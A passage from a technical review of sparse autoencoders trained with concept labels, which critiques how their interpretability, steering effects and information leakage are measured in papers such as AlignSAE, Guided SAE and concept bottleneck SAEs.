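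A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. The "female names" feature is easy to describe, but someone using that description would wrongly predict that it is active on "Lily". Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found a feature that is active on the word "the". This feature is easy to describe and predict but unlikely to be on anyone's list of concepts. A toxicity slot can fit its labels well and still be hard to predict on a single word, because its value there may reflect an insult several words earlier.

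Training on labels can at most make a feature match its chosen name, and even that match can fail on new inputs. With 91 relations, AlignSAE's correct slot was the most active on only 75.7% of unseen questions. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses a stricter test of the match. It takes pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute and checks whether the features matched to that attribute change with it. For SAEs on the image models CLIP and DINOv2, adding features could make the result worse. The same test would suit concept slots, since it could reveal that a "beard" slot actually tracks something that often appears with beards.

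### Where the 32.1% gain comes from

Kulkarni and colleagues report that their concept bottleneck SAE, which deletes weak features and adds slots for missing concepts, improves interpretability by 32.1%. This figure averages the percentage gains on two scores for each of three models: LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-MORE, which answer questions about pictures, and UnCLIP, which generates new pictures from an existing one. One score comes from CLIP-Dissect, and the other is a monosemanticity score from Pach, Karthik and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025).

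| Model | CLIP-Dissect score | Gain | Monosemanticity score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.154 → 0.244 | 58% | 0.517 → 0.556 | 8% |
| LLaVA-MORE | 0.194 → 0.291 | 50% | 0.553 → 0.598 | 8% |
| UnCLIP | 0.058 → 0.092 | 59% | 0.540 → 0.594 | 10% |

The average gain is 56% on the first score and 9% on the second, so 32.1% describes neither of them well.

The CLIP-Dissect score measures how well a feature fits the name CLIP-Dissect gave it. Kulkarni and colleagues average the score over all features, so deleting low-scoring features raises the average even if the remaining features stay the same. For LLaVA-1.5, these deletions account for nearly all of the gain.

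| Features | Number | Average CLIP-Dissect score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 65,536 | 0.154 |
| Deleted features | 35,536 | 0.084 |
| Kept features | 30,000 | 0.238 |
| New slots | About 2,170 | 0.323 |
| Finished SAE | 32,169 | 0.244 |

The kept features already averaged 0.238 with no new training, and adding the slots raised the average only to 0.244. Selection therefore accounts for 0.084 of the 0.090 rise, or 93%. Another of the group's experiments supports this. When they chose which features to keep by steering ability alone, but still added slots, the CLIP-Dissect score was 0.167 and the monosemanticity score was 0.520, both barely above the original SAE's scores.

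Pruning can still help people by leaving them fewer obscure features to search through, but it doesn't make any individual feature clearer. The obscure features also contributed to reconstruction. On average, removing a feature that scored low on both interpretability and steering raised the original SAE's reconstruction error about four times as much as removing one that scored high on both.

The slots' own score of 0.323 is better evidence for the labels. It is well above the kept features' 0.238, even though the slots cover concepts that the kept features missed, which are probably harder. But one CLIP model supplied the slots' labels and another graded them, so a high score could mean that a slot tracks the concept as people understand it, or only that it has learned CLIP's version, including its mistakes.

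As a precaution, Kulkarni and colleagues graded the slots with a larger CLIP model than the one that supplied the labels, and they repeated the evaluation with a total of seven graders. The finished SAE beat the original by 51% to 58% every time, so the gain is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one grader. However, all seven are CLIP-like models, so they may share some of CLIP's errors, and they all graded an SAE without its weakest features. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on CLIP-Dissect's reliability.

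The score also doesn't measure whether a slot matches the name its designers chose. If a "beard" slot's responses match CLIP's scores for "moustache" better than those for "beard", its score reflects its match with "moustache".

### Scoring features by how alike their pictures are

The monosemanticity score needs no names. A separate image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of pictures, with more weight on pairs that both activate the feature strongly:

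$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}.$$

Here *a<sub>n</sub>* is the feature's activation on picture *n*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *s<sub>nm</sub>* is the cosine similarity between the vectors for pictures *n* and *m*. (The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead. That would give every rarely active feature a score near zero, whereas Pach and colleagues report scores up to 1.00, so they presumably used the version here.)

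Suppose a feature activates at 1 on each of two koala pictures whose similarity is 0.9. The feature's score is then 0.9. If it also activates at 0.5 on a picture of a car whose similarity to each koala picture is 0.1, the score falls to (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

This score uses no concept names, so it is a more independent check on the concept bottleneck SAE than CLIP-Dissect is, and it shows a much smaller gain. When the starting point was a plain TopK SAE, the score rose even less, from 0.548 to 0.556.

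But percentages are a poor way to describe these gains, because the score an unselective feature gets depends on the encoder. Pach and colleagues scored CLIP's individual neurons, which respond to all kinds of pictures, and got an average of about 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with CLIP. Kulkarni and colleagues' scores of 0.5 and above suggest that they used a CLIP-type encoder. If an unselective feature would get about 0.48 on their scale too, the original SAE's 0.517 is only 7% of the way from there to a perfect score, and the finished SAE's 0.556 is about twice as far, at 15%.

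Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trace this problem to how encoders arrange pictures. The average similarity between two pictures was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3, and monosemanticity scores followed the same order. Some CLIP features had relatively high scores even though the pictures that activated them were visibly mixed. Even with DINOv3, a feature for animals, textures, boats and food scored higher than one for islands and musical instruments.

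Their alternative compares which SAE features are active on each picture, so it needs no external encoder. If two pictures activate six of the same features, and each also activates four that the other doesn't, their similarity is 6 / 14 = 0.43. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of pictures that activate it. This removes the encoder's influence but makes the score depend on the SAE's other features. If an SAE had several near-copies of one feature, they would be active together and raise the similarity without making any feature easier for a person to understand.

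### How often people agreed with the score

Pach and colleagues tested their score against human judgement. They showed annotators two sets of pictures, each containing the 16 pictures that most strongly activated one feature, and asked in which set the pictures looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. Three annotators judged each of 1,000 pairs of features, and the majority answer counted as the human choice. The 3,000 answers came from 71 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

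The features came from CLIP's own neurons and from three SAEs trained on CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. None of the SAEs used concept labels in training, so the study can help validate the score but offers no direct evidence about alignment.

People chose the feature with the higher score 79.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose with the gap between the two scores, from about 56% for gaps below 0.1 to 81% for gaps between 0.3 and 0.4 and at least 93% for gaps above 0.5. (For the widest gaps, the main text gives 93.5% and the appendix 100%.) The researchers chose similar numbers of pairs at each gap size. Randomly chosen SAE features usually have closer scores, so overall agreement on them would probably be lower.

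This makes the concept bottleneck SAE's gain harder to interpret. When Pach and colleagues used CLIP as the encoder, people agreed with the score on only 55% of pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1. The gain for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.039. If every feature had improved by that amount, people would barely notice. But an average can also rise because a minority of features improve a lot or because the worst ones are gone, and people might notice either change.

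Judging whether pictures look alike is also easier than describing a feature or predicting its activity. The 16 pictures that most strongly activate the visual equivalent of a "female names" feature could look perfectly consistent even if the feature missed half of its concept. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to testing prediction. It adapts a language-model score based on written explanations to vision models and validates it in a user study. It concludes that common proxies for interpretability, such as how sparse an SAE's features are, make it look easier to measure than it is.

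### When a language model does the judging

For text, the usual automatic score is modeled on a person making predictions. One language model writes a description of a feature from passages that activate it. A second model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. The prediction step is essential because, as *DECODE* (2026) points out, activating examples help people see a pattern but do not test whether an explanation is specific to that pattern.

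Jin and colleagues compared their automatic judge, GPT-5-mini, with people when they evaluated C2R, their method for reducing absorption without labels. For each of 128 features per SAE, one model wrote a description from 15 samples, and GPT-5-mini predicted whether the feature would be active on 15 new ones. Its answers matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74.

The match rate may be less impressive than it looks. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, and the model and the people answered "yes" equally often, only about 5.5% of their answers were "yes". A judge that always answered "no" would then have matched people about 94.5% of the time. The correlation is more informative because always answering "no" would not produce a positive correlation.

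Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a rule that ignores the explanations can outscore GPT-4 on OpenAI's benchmark for explanations of neurons. The benchmark is flawed because it lists each neuron's most activating passages first. Predicting activity on the first five passages gave a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, against 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen then cut passages from natural text at random points, so that position revealed almost nothing, and the best fixed rule fell to 0.015. On these passages, one automatic judge reached 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled among features. That gap is much better evidence that the judge used the explanations than a high score on the original benchmark.

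Even a careful judge can give a high score to a feature with several meanings. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. About 90% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain neither. The explanation "mentions of Socrates" would then look perfect, because the judge would correctly predict no activity on every token, and the test would not reveal that the feature also responds to Los Angeles.

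A better sample would expose the flaw in that explanation, but a feature with unrelated meanings could still score well. Prediction scores measure whether someone can describe a feature, and a description can list several meanings. The explanation "Socrates or Los Angeles" would predict the feature correctly on any sample and deserve a high score, even though the two meanings are unrelated.

In Zhang and Wang's own scoring method, a judge sees three passages, with low, medium and high activation, and ranks them using only the explanation. They tested it on 80 artificial features by comparing each correct explanation with one that swapped the medium and high cases. The correct explanation scored higher for all 80 features with their method, for 67 with a method that sorts activations into fixed bands, and for at most 22 with methods that test only whether the feature is active. Their method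 is better at detecting wrong explanations, but an explanation that correctly lists unrelated meanings could still pass.

They then scored more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. The judge ranked all three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most to the total activation, and 64.1% for the rest. This gap is small, but it was much larger for some types of SAE, such as Batch TopK, where the figures were 61.5% for the top quarter and 69.9% for the bottom quarter. An average that counts every feature equally can therefore make an SAE look more understandable than the features that contribute most to its activation. This may matter for AlignSAE, whose alignment loss always favours a higher activation in the correct slot. Its slots may well be among the dominant features, so their scores should not be averaged together with those of the 10,000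 free features.

### People have yet to compare aligned and unaligned features

No published study appears to have asked people to rate label-trained features against features from an otherwise similar SAE trained without labels. Two of the projects that align image features come close to addressing this question.

In their work on CASL, He et al. asked 10 participants to rate edited images. Each participant saw an original image, a description of the intended change (such as "smiling"), and an edited image, but not the name of the editing method. They rated from 1 to 10 how well the edit matched the description and, separately, how well it preserved the person's identity. He et al. report that these ratings largely followed the same trends as their automatic measure of editing precision.

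That study compared CASL with other ways of editing images, so it provides little evidence about whether CASL's features are easier to understand than unaligned ones. Nobody had to describe a feature or predict when it would be active. In a separate automatic test, He and colleagues used the single feature most strongly associated with each of five facial attributes to detect that attribute. Accuracy was between 65.5% and 75.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 16 features per attribute, it rose to between 81.8% and 99.3%. The top "smiling" feature alone would therefore be a rather unreliable guide to which faces were smiling.

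Ding and colleagues evaluated Concept-SAE by measuring how well its concepts stayed in the right part of an image and by inspecting some of its free tokens themselves, using the eight images that activated each one most strongly. They collected no human ratings. They found meaningful free tokens, but because they were looking for good examples, their search cannot show how common such tokens are.

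A fair test would train three SAEs that differ only in their labels: one with the correct labels, one without labels, and one with the same labels shuffled among the inputs. For each concept, the researchers would take the slot from each labelled SAE and use separate data to find the best matching feature in the unlabelled one. The search matters because an arbitrary unlabelled feature would be too easy to beat.

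Raters would not know which SAE a feature came from or see the list of concepts. One group would write a description of the feature after looking at inputs from across its whole activation range. Another would use the description to predict the feature's activity on held-out inputs, including near misses. For a "birth city" slot, these might include "Where did she grow up?" and "When was she born?" The researchers would repeat the test with descriptions swapped between features, as Chen did, to measure how well raters could predict without a relevant description.

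The features would also need matched activation rates. A rater who always predicts "inactive" is right 99% of the time about a feature active on 1% of inputs, but only 80% of the time about one active on 20%. Researchers could set thresholds so that each feature counts as active on the same share of inputs, then test raters on equal numbers of active and inactive cases.

Some automatic scores have a similar problem with rare features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently a feature responds to texts in different categories. On a dataset with 14 categories, the average score was 0.405 for Gemma-2-2B's own neurons and 0.680 for an SAE with about 65,000 features. But a feature gets the maximum score if all its activations come from one category. A feature active on only one text would therefore get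 the maximum, even though one text is little evidence of what the feature means.

The SAE with shuffled labels would show how much of any advantage comes from reserving and training a slot, regardless of what the labels mean. If correctly labelled slots beat both controls on prediction, the labels would have made those features easier to understand. If they only matched their assigned names better, the labels would have made it easier to find a feature for a given concept. Raters should also judge a random sample of free features, since labels could improve the slots while making the rest of the SAE harder to understand.

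The researchers would need roughly 1,250 independent answers per SAE to have a good chance of detecting a rise in prediction accuracy from 70% to 75%. Pach and colleagues paid two cents an answer, or about $60 for all 3,000. Writing and using descriptions takes longer than comparing pictures, but it should still cost much less than training the SAEs.

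## Whether changing an aligned feature changes the model's answer

People could understand a slot perfectly even if it had no effect on the model's output. Binding scores and human ratings depend only on when a feature is active. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the feature's direction affects the rest of the model.

### Asking for a birth date and getting a university

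Yang and colleagues do this with a swap test. They ask GPT-2 about one fact and push its activations towards the slot for a different one:

$$h' = h + \alpha v_j.$$

Here *h* is the activation vector at the end of the question, *v<sub>j</sub>* is the decoder column of slot *j*, and α is the strength of the push. The later layers then run as usual. A swap succeeds only if GPT-2 gives the correct answer for the new fact about the same person.

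In one case, GPT-2 normally answers a question about a person's birth date with "24 March 1964". Adding the university slot's direction at a strength of 2 changes the answer to "Wesleyan University", where that person studied.

Getting the model to name the correct university is hard because the university slot has one direction for all 1,000 people, which cannot contain any individual's university. The later layers have to use the added vector as a signal that the question concerns a university, then combine it with information about the person. Merely making university names more likely would seldom produce the right one out of 341.

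At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time at a strength of 1, 85% at 2 and 23% at 10. At layer 0, where the slots barely bind to their concepts, the rate was 4%. Yang and colleagues also checked whether the model still gave the right kind of answer when a swap failed at layer 6, such as the wrong university instead of a date. The table shows their counts as shares of all 1,000 swaps.

| Strength | Correct answer | Right kind, wrong answer | Wrong kind |
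|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.6% | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 63.6% | 13.0% |

The model gives the right kind of answer in 96.2% of all swaps at a strength of 2, but in only 87.0% at a strength of 10. Among failed swaps alone, the share rises from 75.3% to 83.0%. Yang and colleagues take this rise to suggest that a stronger push moves the model more reliably to the right kind of answer. But there are five times as many failures at 10, including many swaps that would have succeeded at 2.

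A strong push mostly damages the answer's link to the person. When GPT-2 was asked where Jesse Kian Tate went to college, with a push of 10 towards "major", it answered "Geography", but Tate's major was physical therapy. GPT-2 rescales the activation vector before each later layer uses it, so a very large addition makes everything else in the vector relatively smaller, probably including the information that identifies the person.

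### Two figures for the same test

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, but its results table gives 84.7%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The failure counts fit the lower figure, since 154 of 1,000 swaps failed and a 94.8% success rate would mean only about 52 failures. Counting every answer of the right kind as a success would give 96.2%, so that looser criterion does not explain the 94.8% figure.

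The appendix describes two versions of the test. One adds the new slot's direction, as in the formula above. The other sets the original fact's slot to zero, sets the new one to α, and replaces GPT-2's activations with the SAE's output. The appendix gives a success rate of about 85% for both, so the choice of version doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the 84.7% figure has better support.

### Having an effect and being in ordinary use

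A successful swap shows that the slot's direction affects the output in the way the slot's name suggests, but GPT-2 may not rely on this direction when it answers ordinary questions.

A direction can detect a concept and steer the model's answers even if the model doesn't use it to answer real questions. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is 1 on university questions but has no effect on the later layers. A second entry is always 0 in normal use, but raising it would make the model name a university. The direction (1, 1) would detect university questions through the first entry and steer the model through the second, although the model normally uses neither.

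AlignSAE has some protection against this because a slot's direction is trained through reconstruction, and including an entry that never changes would not improve reconstruction. A direction trained for its effect on the output, as in CASL, has less protection. The precision of the swaps is also encouraging, because the later layers used the added vector to retrieve facts about particular people, much as they would for a real question.

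Removing a direction would test more directly whether GPT-2 ordinarily uses it. Researchers could subtract the birth date slot's contribution from the activations on birth date questions, without replacing it, and check whether GPT-2 still gives the right date. If it did, the model would have another way to identify the question. They could also set the university slot to the value it takes on real university questions, to keep the change within the model's normal range. A strength of 2 does not guarantee that, because its effect depends on the length of the slot's direction.

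Yang and colleagues report that steering has few side effects, but their evidence is weak. They steered GPT-2 as it continued neutral openings such as "Once upon a time", and the continuations began with a date, a major or a city, depending on the slot. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the texts from 1 to 5. Average coherence was 1.0 without steering and 1.1 with it. Since the unsteered texts already had the lowest possible score, the ratings could not show a loss of coherence.

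They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Steering towards the correct slot reduced it by more than five orders of magnitude, to about 3,438, so the unsteered model's perplexity was above 300 million. Guessing evenly among all the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would give 50,257. A model that had memorised the answers should do far better than guessing, so the unsteered figure must reflect something else, perhaps the wording of the questions, which GPT-2 was not trained to predict.

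### Perfect binding with little control

In the two-step task, which asks about people such as the classmate of Barbara's mentor, being able to read a concept did not mean being able to control it. Binding was perfect at both steps, but swaps succeeded at most 7.86% of the time, at a strength of about 50. The success rate for an SAE trained without labels was between 1.5% and 2.7%.

The task involves only 60 people, so naming one at random would be right about 1.7% of the time. The unsupervised SAE therefore gave practically no control. AlignSAE gave some, but more than 90% of swaps still failed. The gap between the two SAEs depends partly on how the researchers chose a feature for each relation in the unsupervised SAE. If they didn't search for the best match, near-chance results would be unsurprising.

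Yang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to changing the activations at only one position in one layer. When GPT-2 computes the second name, it also draws on information from all the earlier positions, which still reflect the original question. They suggest changing several positions and layers at once. Their explanation is plausible, although the swaps for biographical facts also changed a single position and mostly worked.

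Another possibility is that GPT-2 often lacks the fact needed for the new answer. The inputs include short sentences that state the two facts needed for the original answer. If a swap replaces "classmate" with "boss", those sentences may not mention the boss, so GPT-2 could answer correctly only if it had learned who the boss is during training. A test could ask GPT-2 for the new fact directly and count only the swaps for which it answers correctly.

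Results from earlier in GPT-2's training also suggest that a concept can be readable before the model uses it well. Binding at the first step rose from 38.4% to 100% and levelled off before the largest rise in accuracy on new questions. Yang and colleagues interpret this as hidden progress towards a general solution. But the questions name their relations, so the slots may partly have reflected the wording.

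### A probe reads as well but steers less well

For the two-step task, Yang and colleagues also steered GPT-2 with the linear probe that had matched the slots at identifying relations. To swap relations, they subtracted the probe's direction for the original relation and added its direction for the new one:

$$h' = h - \alpha w_{\text{old}} + \alpha w_{\text{new}}.$$

This seems to give the probe an advantage, since the corresponding test for AlignSAE only adds a direction. AlignSAE's swaps still succeeded more often.

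A likely reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the one the concept adds to the activations. Suppose a concept adds (1, 1), but the second entry also varies a great deal for unrelated reasons. A good probe would rely almost entirely on the first entry, so its direction would be close to (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the activations would supply only half of what the concept normally adds.

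A probe uses one vector per concept, both to detect the concept and to intervene on it. A slot's encoder row and decoder column can differ, so the column can point along (1, 1) even if the row relies on the first entry. This advantage comes from reconstruction, so an ordinary SAE feature has it too. The labels specify which feature to use and make it respond to the right concept.

### Training without one of the loss terms

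Yang and colleagues tested which terms of the loss matter by training versions of the biography SAE with individual terms left out. Without the orthogonality term, which penalises covariance between slots and free features, binding fell from 1.000 to 0.711 and swap success fell to 0.046. The slots still identified most questions but had almost no control over the answers.

This could be because only reconstruction trains a slot's decoder column. Suppose several free features also track birth city and together rebuild everything the concept adds to the activations. The slot's column then has nothing left to rebuild, so it can shrink to near zero. The labels keep the slot active on birth city questions, but adding its column changes very little.

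Removing the value term, which trains each slot to help predict the answer, had the opposite effect. Binding fell almost to chance, but swaps still succeeded up to 72% of the time at a strength of 100. These slots could control the answers even though comparing their activations did not identify the question.

This could happen if, for example, the birth date slot were at 10 on every question, while each of the other slots was at 5 on its own questions and at 0 otherwise. The birth date slot would always have the highest value, so binding would be exactly at chance, but each slot's direction could still match its concept and work in a swap. However, the alignment term was still in the loss and is nearly a linear probe, so it should prevent this pattern. The low binding score therefore remains hard to explain.

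Yang and colleagues conclude that each component is necessary for robust control. The evidence is convincing for the orthogonality term, but the results suggest that the slots still work without the value term, although they need a much stronger intervention and succeed somewhat less often. The binding score is a poor guide to control in both cases, since the version with the better score had by far the worse control.

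### Steering Llama with a Guided SAE

Härle and colleagues tested steering on a larger model and less artificial concepts. They used Guided SAE slots to make Llama 3 8B's text less toxic, more Shakespearean or less revealing of private information. Their success rate is the average of a classifier's score for the concept and a language model's score for grammar and coherence. The difference vector in the table is a steering vector calculated as the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

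| Method | Toxicity | Shakespearean style | Toxicity and style together | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Difference vector | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Guided SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The Guided SAE beat the ordinary one on all four tasks. It clearly beat the difference vector on style and privacy, had a negligible advantage on toxicity, and tied with it when steering both toxicity and style. Three other steering methods never beat the difference vector. A language model that compared whole continuations also preferred those from the Guided SAE.

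The success rate makes some of these results hard to interpret. Unsteered Llama already scores 0.89 on toxicity, which leaves little room for improvement. Averaging can also hide a trade-off, because incoherent text in perfect Shakespearean style would score 0.5, the same as perfectly coherent modern English with no Shakespearean style.

Härle and colleagues attribute the improvement to adjusting the steering strength according to how active the slot is. But they make that adjustment only when steering several concepts at once. It could therefore explain the privacy result, which involves 24 slots, but not the results for toxicity or style alone. The slot's direction more likely explains those results.

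Peng and colleagues argued that SAEs do worse than simple methods at steering towards known concepts. In this table, the ordinary SAE does trail the difference vector on three of the four tasks, and using labels closes that gap. Härle and colleagues did not test plain prompting, so their comparison doesn't show whether a Guided SAE steers better than prompting does.

Labels can also improve steering without reserving a slot for each concept. *SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses linear classifiers to select a small set of SAE features, then trains a steering vector confined to those features. It reports higher success rates than existing methods on sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning, with little loss of text quality. Because the vector combines several features, good control over a concept does not require confining the concept to one slot.

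### Steering from a blank picture

In image models, Kulkarni and colleagues tested every feature of their original SAE for steerability. They set one feature at a time to 50 and asked LLaVA to describe a plain white image in one word. They scored each feature by the similarity between LLaVA's answer and the name CLIP-Dissect had given the feature, measured with a language model that turns text into vectors.

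Of the 65,536 features, 18.84% counted as both interpretable and steerable, meaning that they scored above average on both scales. If the scores had been unrelated, the share would have been 17.0%. Steerability was above average for 49% of the more interpretable features and 41% of the less interpretable ones. How well a feature matches its name therefore only slightly helps to predict whether it can steer LLaVA.

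Kulkarni and colleagues deleted weak features and added slots for missing concepts. They then repeated the test in two ways, setting all the other features to zero or leaving them at the values the white image produced.

| Features | Others at zero | Others at white-image values |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted features | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Kept features | 0.263 | 0.252 |
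| New slots | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Finished SAE | 0.261 | 0.250 |

The new slots steer less well than the kept features, but the comparison is unfair because Kulkarni and colleagues used steerability to decide which features to keep and did not select the slots this way. The slots steer better than the average feature of the original SAE, even though they cover concepts that the kept features lack. Individual slots are still unreliable. The "trees" slot made LLaVA answer "trees", but the "canine" slot made it answer "computer".

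The slots slightly lower the finished SAE's average, so all of its improvement over the original SAE on LLaVA comes from deleting weak features. The reported 14.5% average gain in steerability across three models is too high. For LLaVA-MORE, the two scores rose by 7.3% and 6.8%, an average of 7.0%, but the paper reports their sum, 14.0%. Correcting this lowers the overall gain to 12.2%.

### Interpretability scores as a guide to steering

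*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 90 SAEs trained on language models without concept labels, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. It measured interpretability with the usual automatic score for how well a written description predicts a feature's activity. For steering, a language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores zero.

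The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs would therefore steer better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs but about zero or negative among the least sparse.

Many features barely affect a model's output, which could have obscured a stronger relationship. Wang and colleagues therefore raised one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the probability of the most likely next token. Steering with the features that caused the largest changes roughly doubled the average score, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. But the correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to 0.08, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

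Part of that fall may come from how the researchers selected features. For each SAE, they tried several groups of features and kept the one that steered best. This gives luck more influence on the final scores, which tends to weaken a correlation. The study also compares averages for whole SAEs, so it does not directly test whether the more interpretable features within an SAE steer better. The image results do test that, and they also show only a weak relationship.

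For a concept slot, a direct steering test is therefore more informative than an interpretability score. General SAE benchmarks cannot safely replace that test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) examined the measures in SAEBench, including two that turn off selected features and measure the effect on a probe's accuracy. Those two gave unreliable results in several checks, which included repeated runs on the same SAE and tests on synthetic SAEs with known features. The paper recommends against using either to evaluate SAEs.

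## What concept slots carry beyond their labels, and what escapes them

A steering test sets a slot's strength in advance, so it doesn't show what that strength means on an ordinary question or what the free features represent at the same time. Both matter for the claim that "this feature is the model's birth-city concept", which implies that the slot represents only birth city and that nothing else in the code represents it.

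Information can leak into a concept slot or out of it. A slot's strength may carry information beyond its label. If the birth city slot is at 8 for people born in Chicago and at 10 for people born in Houston, its strength partly depends on the city, so the 10 isn't a clearer sign of a birth-city question than the 8. The free features may also carry information about the concept. If they do, an inactive slot doesn't prove that the concept is absent, and deleting the slot doesn't remove all the information about it.

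### Reading odd and even from digits that were never there

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Researchers first studied it in concept bottleneck models. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the input affects the final prediction only through a layer of predicted concepts, so people can understand that prediction only if the concept scores don't leak.

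Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this by shrinking the layer to a single concept. The task was to grade the severity of knee arthritis from x-rays. A predictor that received the concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. When the researchers trained the concept and grade networks together, with only one number passing between them, the error was 0.44 to 0.50. That number must have carried information about severity that the concept's true value lacks.

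Training the two networks together rewards such leakage, so one remedy is to finish training the concept network first. Margeloiu and colleagues report that this brought the error close to that of the true concept, though in their results it was still lower for nine of the ten concepts (0.61 against 0.70 for one of them).

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated the cause with deliberately useless concepts. They used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with no 4s or 5s. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so both labels were "no" for every image and carried no information. They trained a small network to predict the two concepts, froze it, and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two output probabilities. The second network was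 right on 69% of new images, compared with 50% for guessing.

The first network's training did not involve odd and even, but its outputs still varied from image to image because they are continuous functions of the pixels. The score for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Rounding both scores to "no" would have removed this information.

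Rounding is less effective when there are many concepts. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless concepts by dividing the space of images at random. With 100 of these concepts, the yes-or-no labels predicted whether a number was odd or even with 78% accuracy, and the predicted probabilities did so with 92%. The pattern across 91 slots could likewise reveal a good deal about an input even if each slot were only on or off.

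A third experiment tested whether unlabelled units, like an SAE's free features, keep other information out of the labelled ones. Each example had three independent numbers, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. The researchers labelled the signs of only the first two. They measured leakage as each labelled unit's AUC for predicting the third sign, which is the probability that a positive case scores higher than a negative one (0.5 is guessing).

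| Bottleneck | AUC for the third sign, first unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelled units | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Two labelled units and one unlabelled | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Three labelled units | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The spare unit removed more than half of the leakage caused by the missing label. Mahinpei and colleagues are more pessimistic, partly because the spare unit's AUC for the third sign averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs. But an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because nothing determines whether the unit's output rises or falls with the concept. A spread this wide suggests that the unit often tracked the missing concept, with its output reversed in some runs. Free features probably reduce leakage into the slots but don't eliminate it.

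### Accurate concepts can still leak

More recent work measures leakage as surplus information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define the leakage of concept *i* about a task as

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is the true label, *ĉ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's score for the concept, and *y* is the correct answer to the task. The result is the extra share of uncertainty about the answer that the score removes. A companion measure compares pairs of concepts in a similar way.

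They then compared pairs of models with similar concept accuracy. In one pair, the accuracies were 0.993 and 0.995. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the first model was as accurate on the task as the true concepts allow, while the second fell 30 percentage points short. In another pair, both models had perfect concept accuracy, but one fell 67 points short. AlignSAE's binding score is also a measure of concept accuracy, so a perfect score at layer 6 cannot rule out leakage.

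Parisini and colleagues attribute leakage partly to scores that can carry more information than their labels need. Giving the labels more weight reduced leakage, but less for unbounded scores than for probabilities. AlignSAE's slots have no upper bound, whereas Guided SAE's lie between 0 and 1. El Harzli and colleagues' supervised decoder avoids this kind of leakage altogether, because a concept's entries depend only on its label.

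A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the two measures to four designs, with one training run each. One of them, ECBM, scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. An SAE's slots could likewise show little leakage because its free features carry most of the task information.

Some researchers try to remove the surplus during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a term that encourages each unit to keep only information relevant to its concept. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that concept lists are seldom complete. If recognising reptiles depends on scales and nobody labelled scales, a model without leakage will do badly. On this view, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate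 and still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts.

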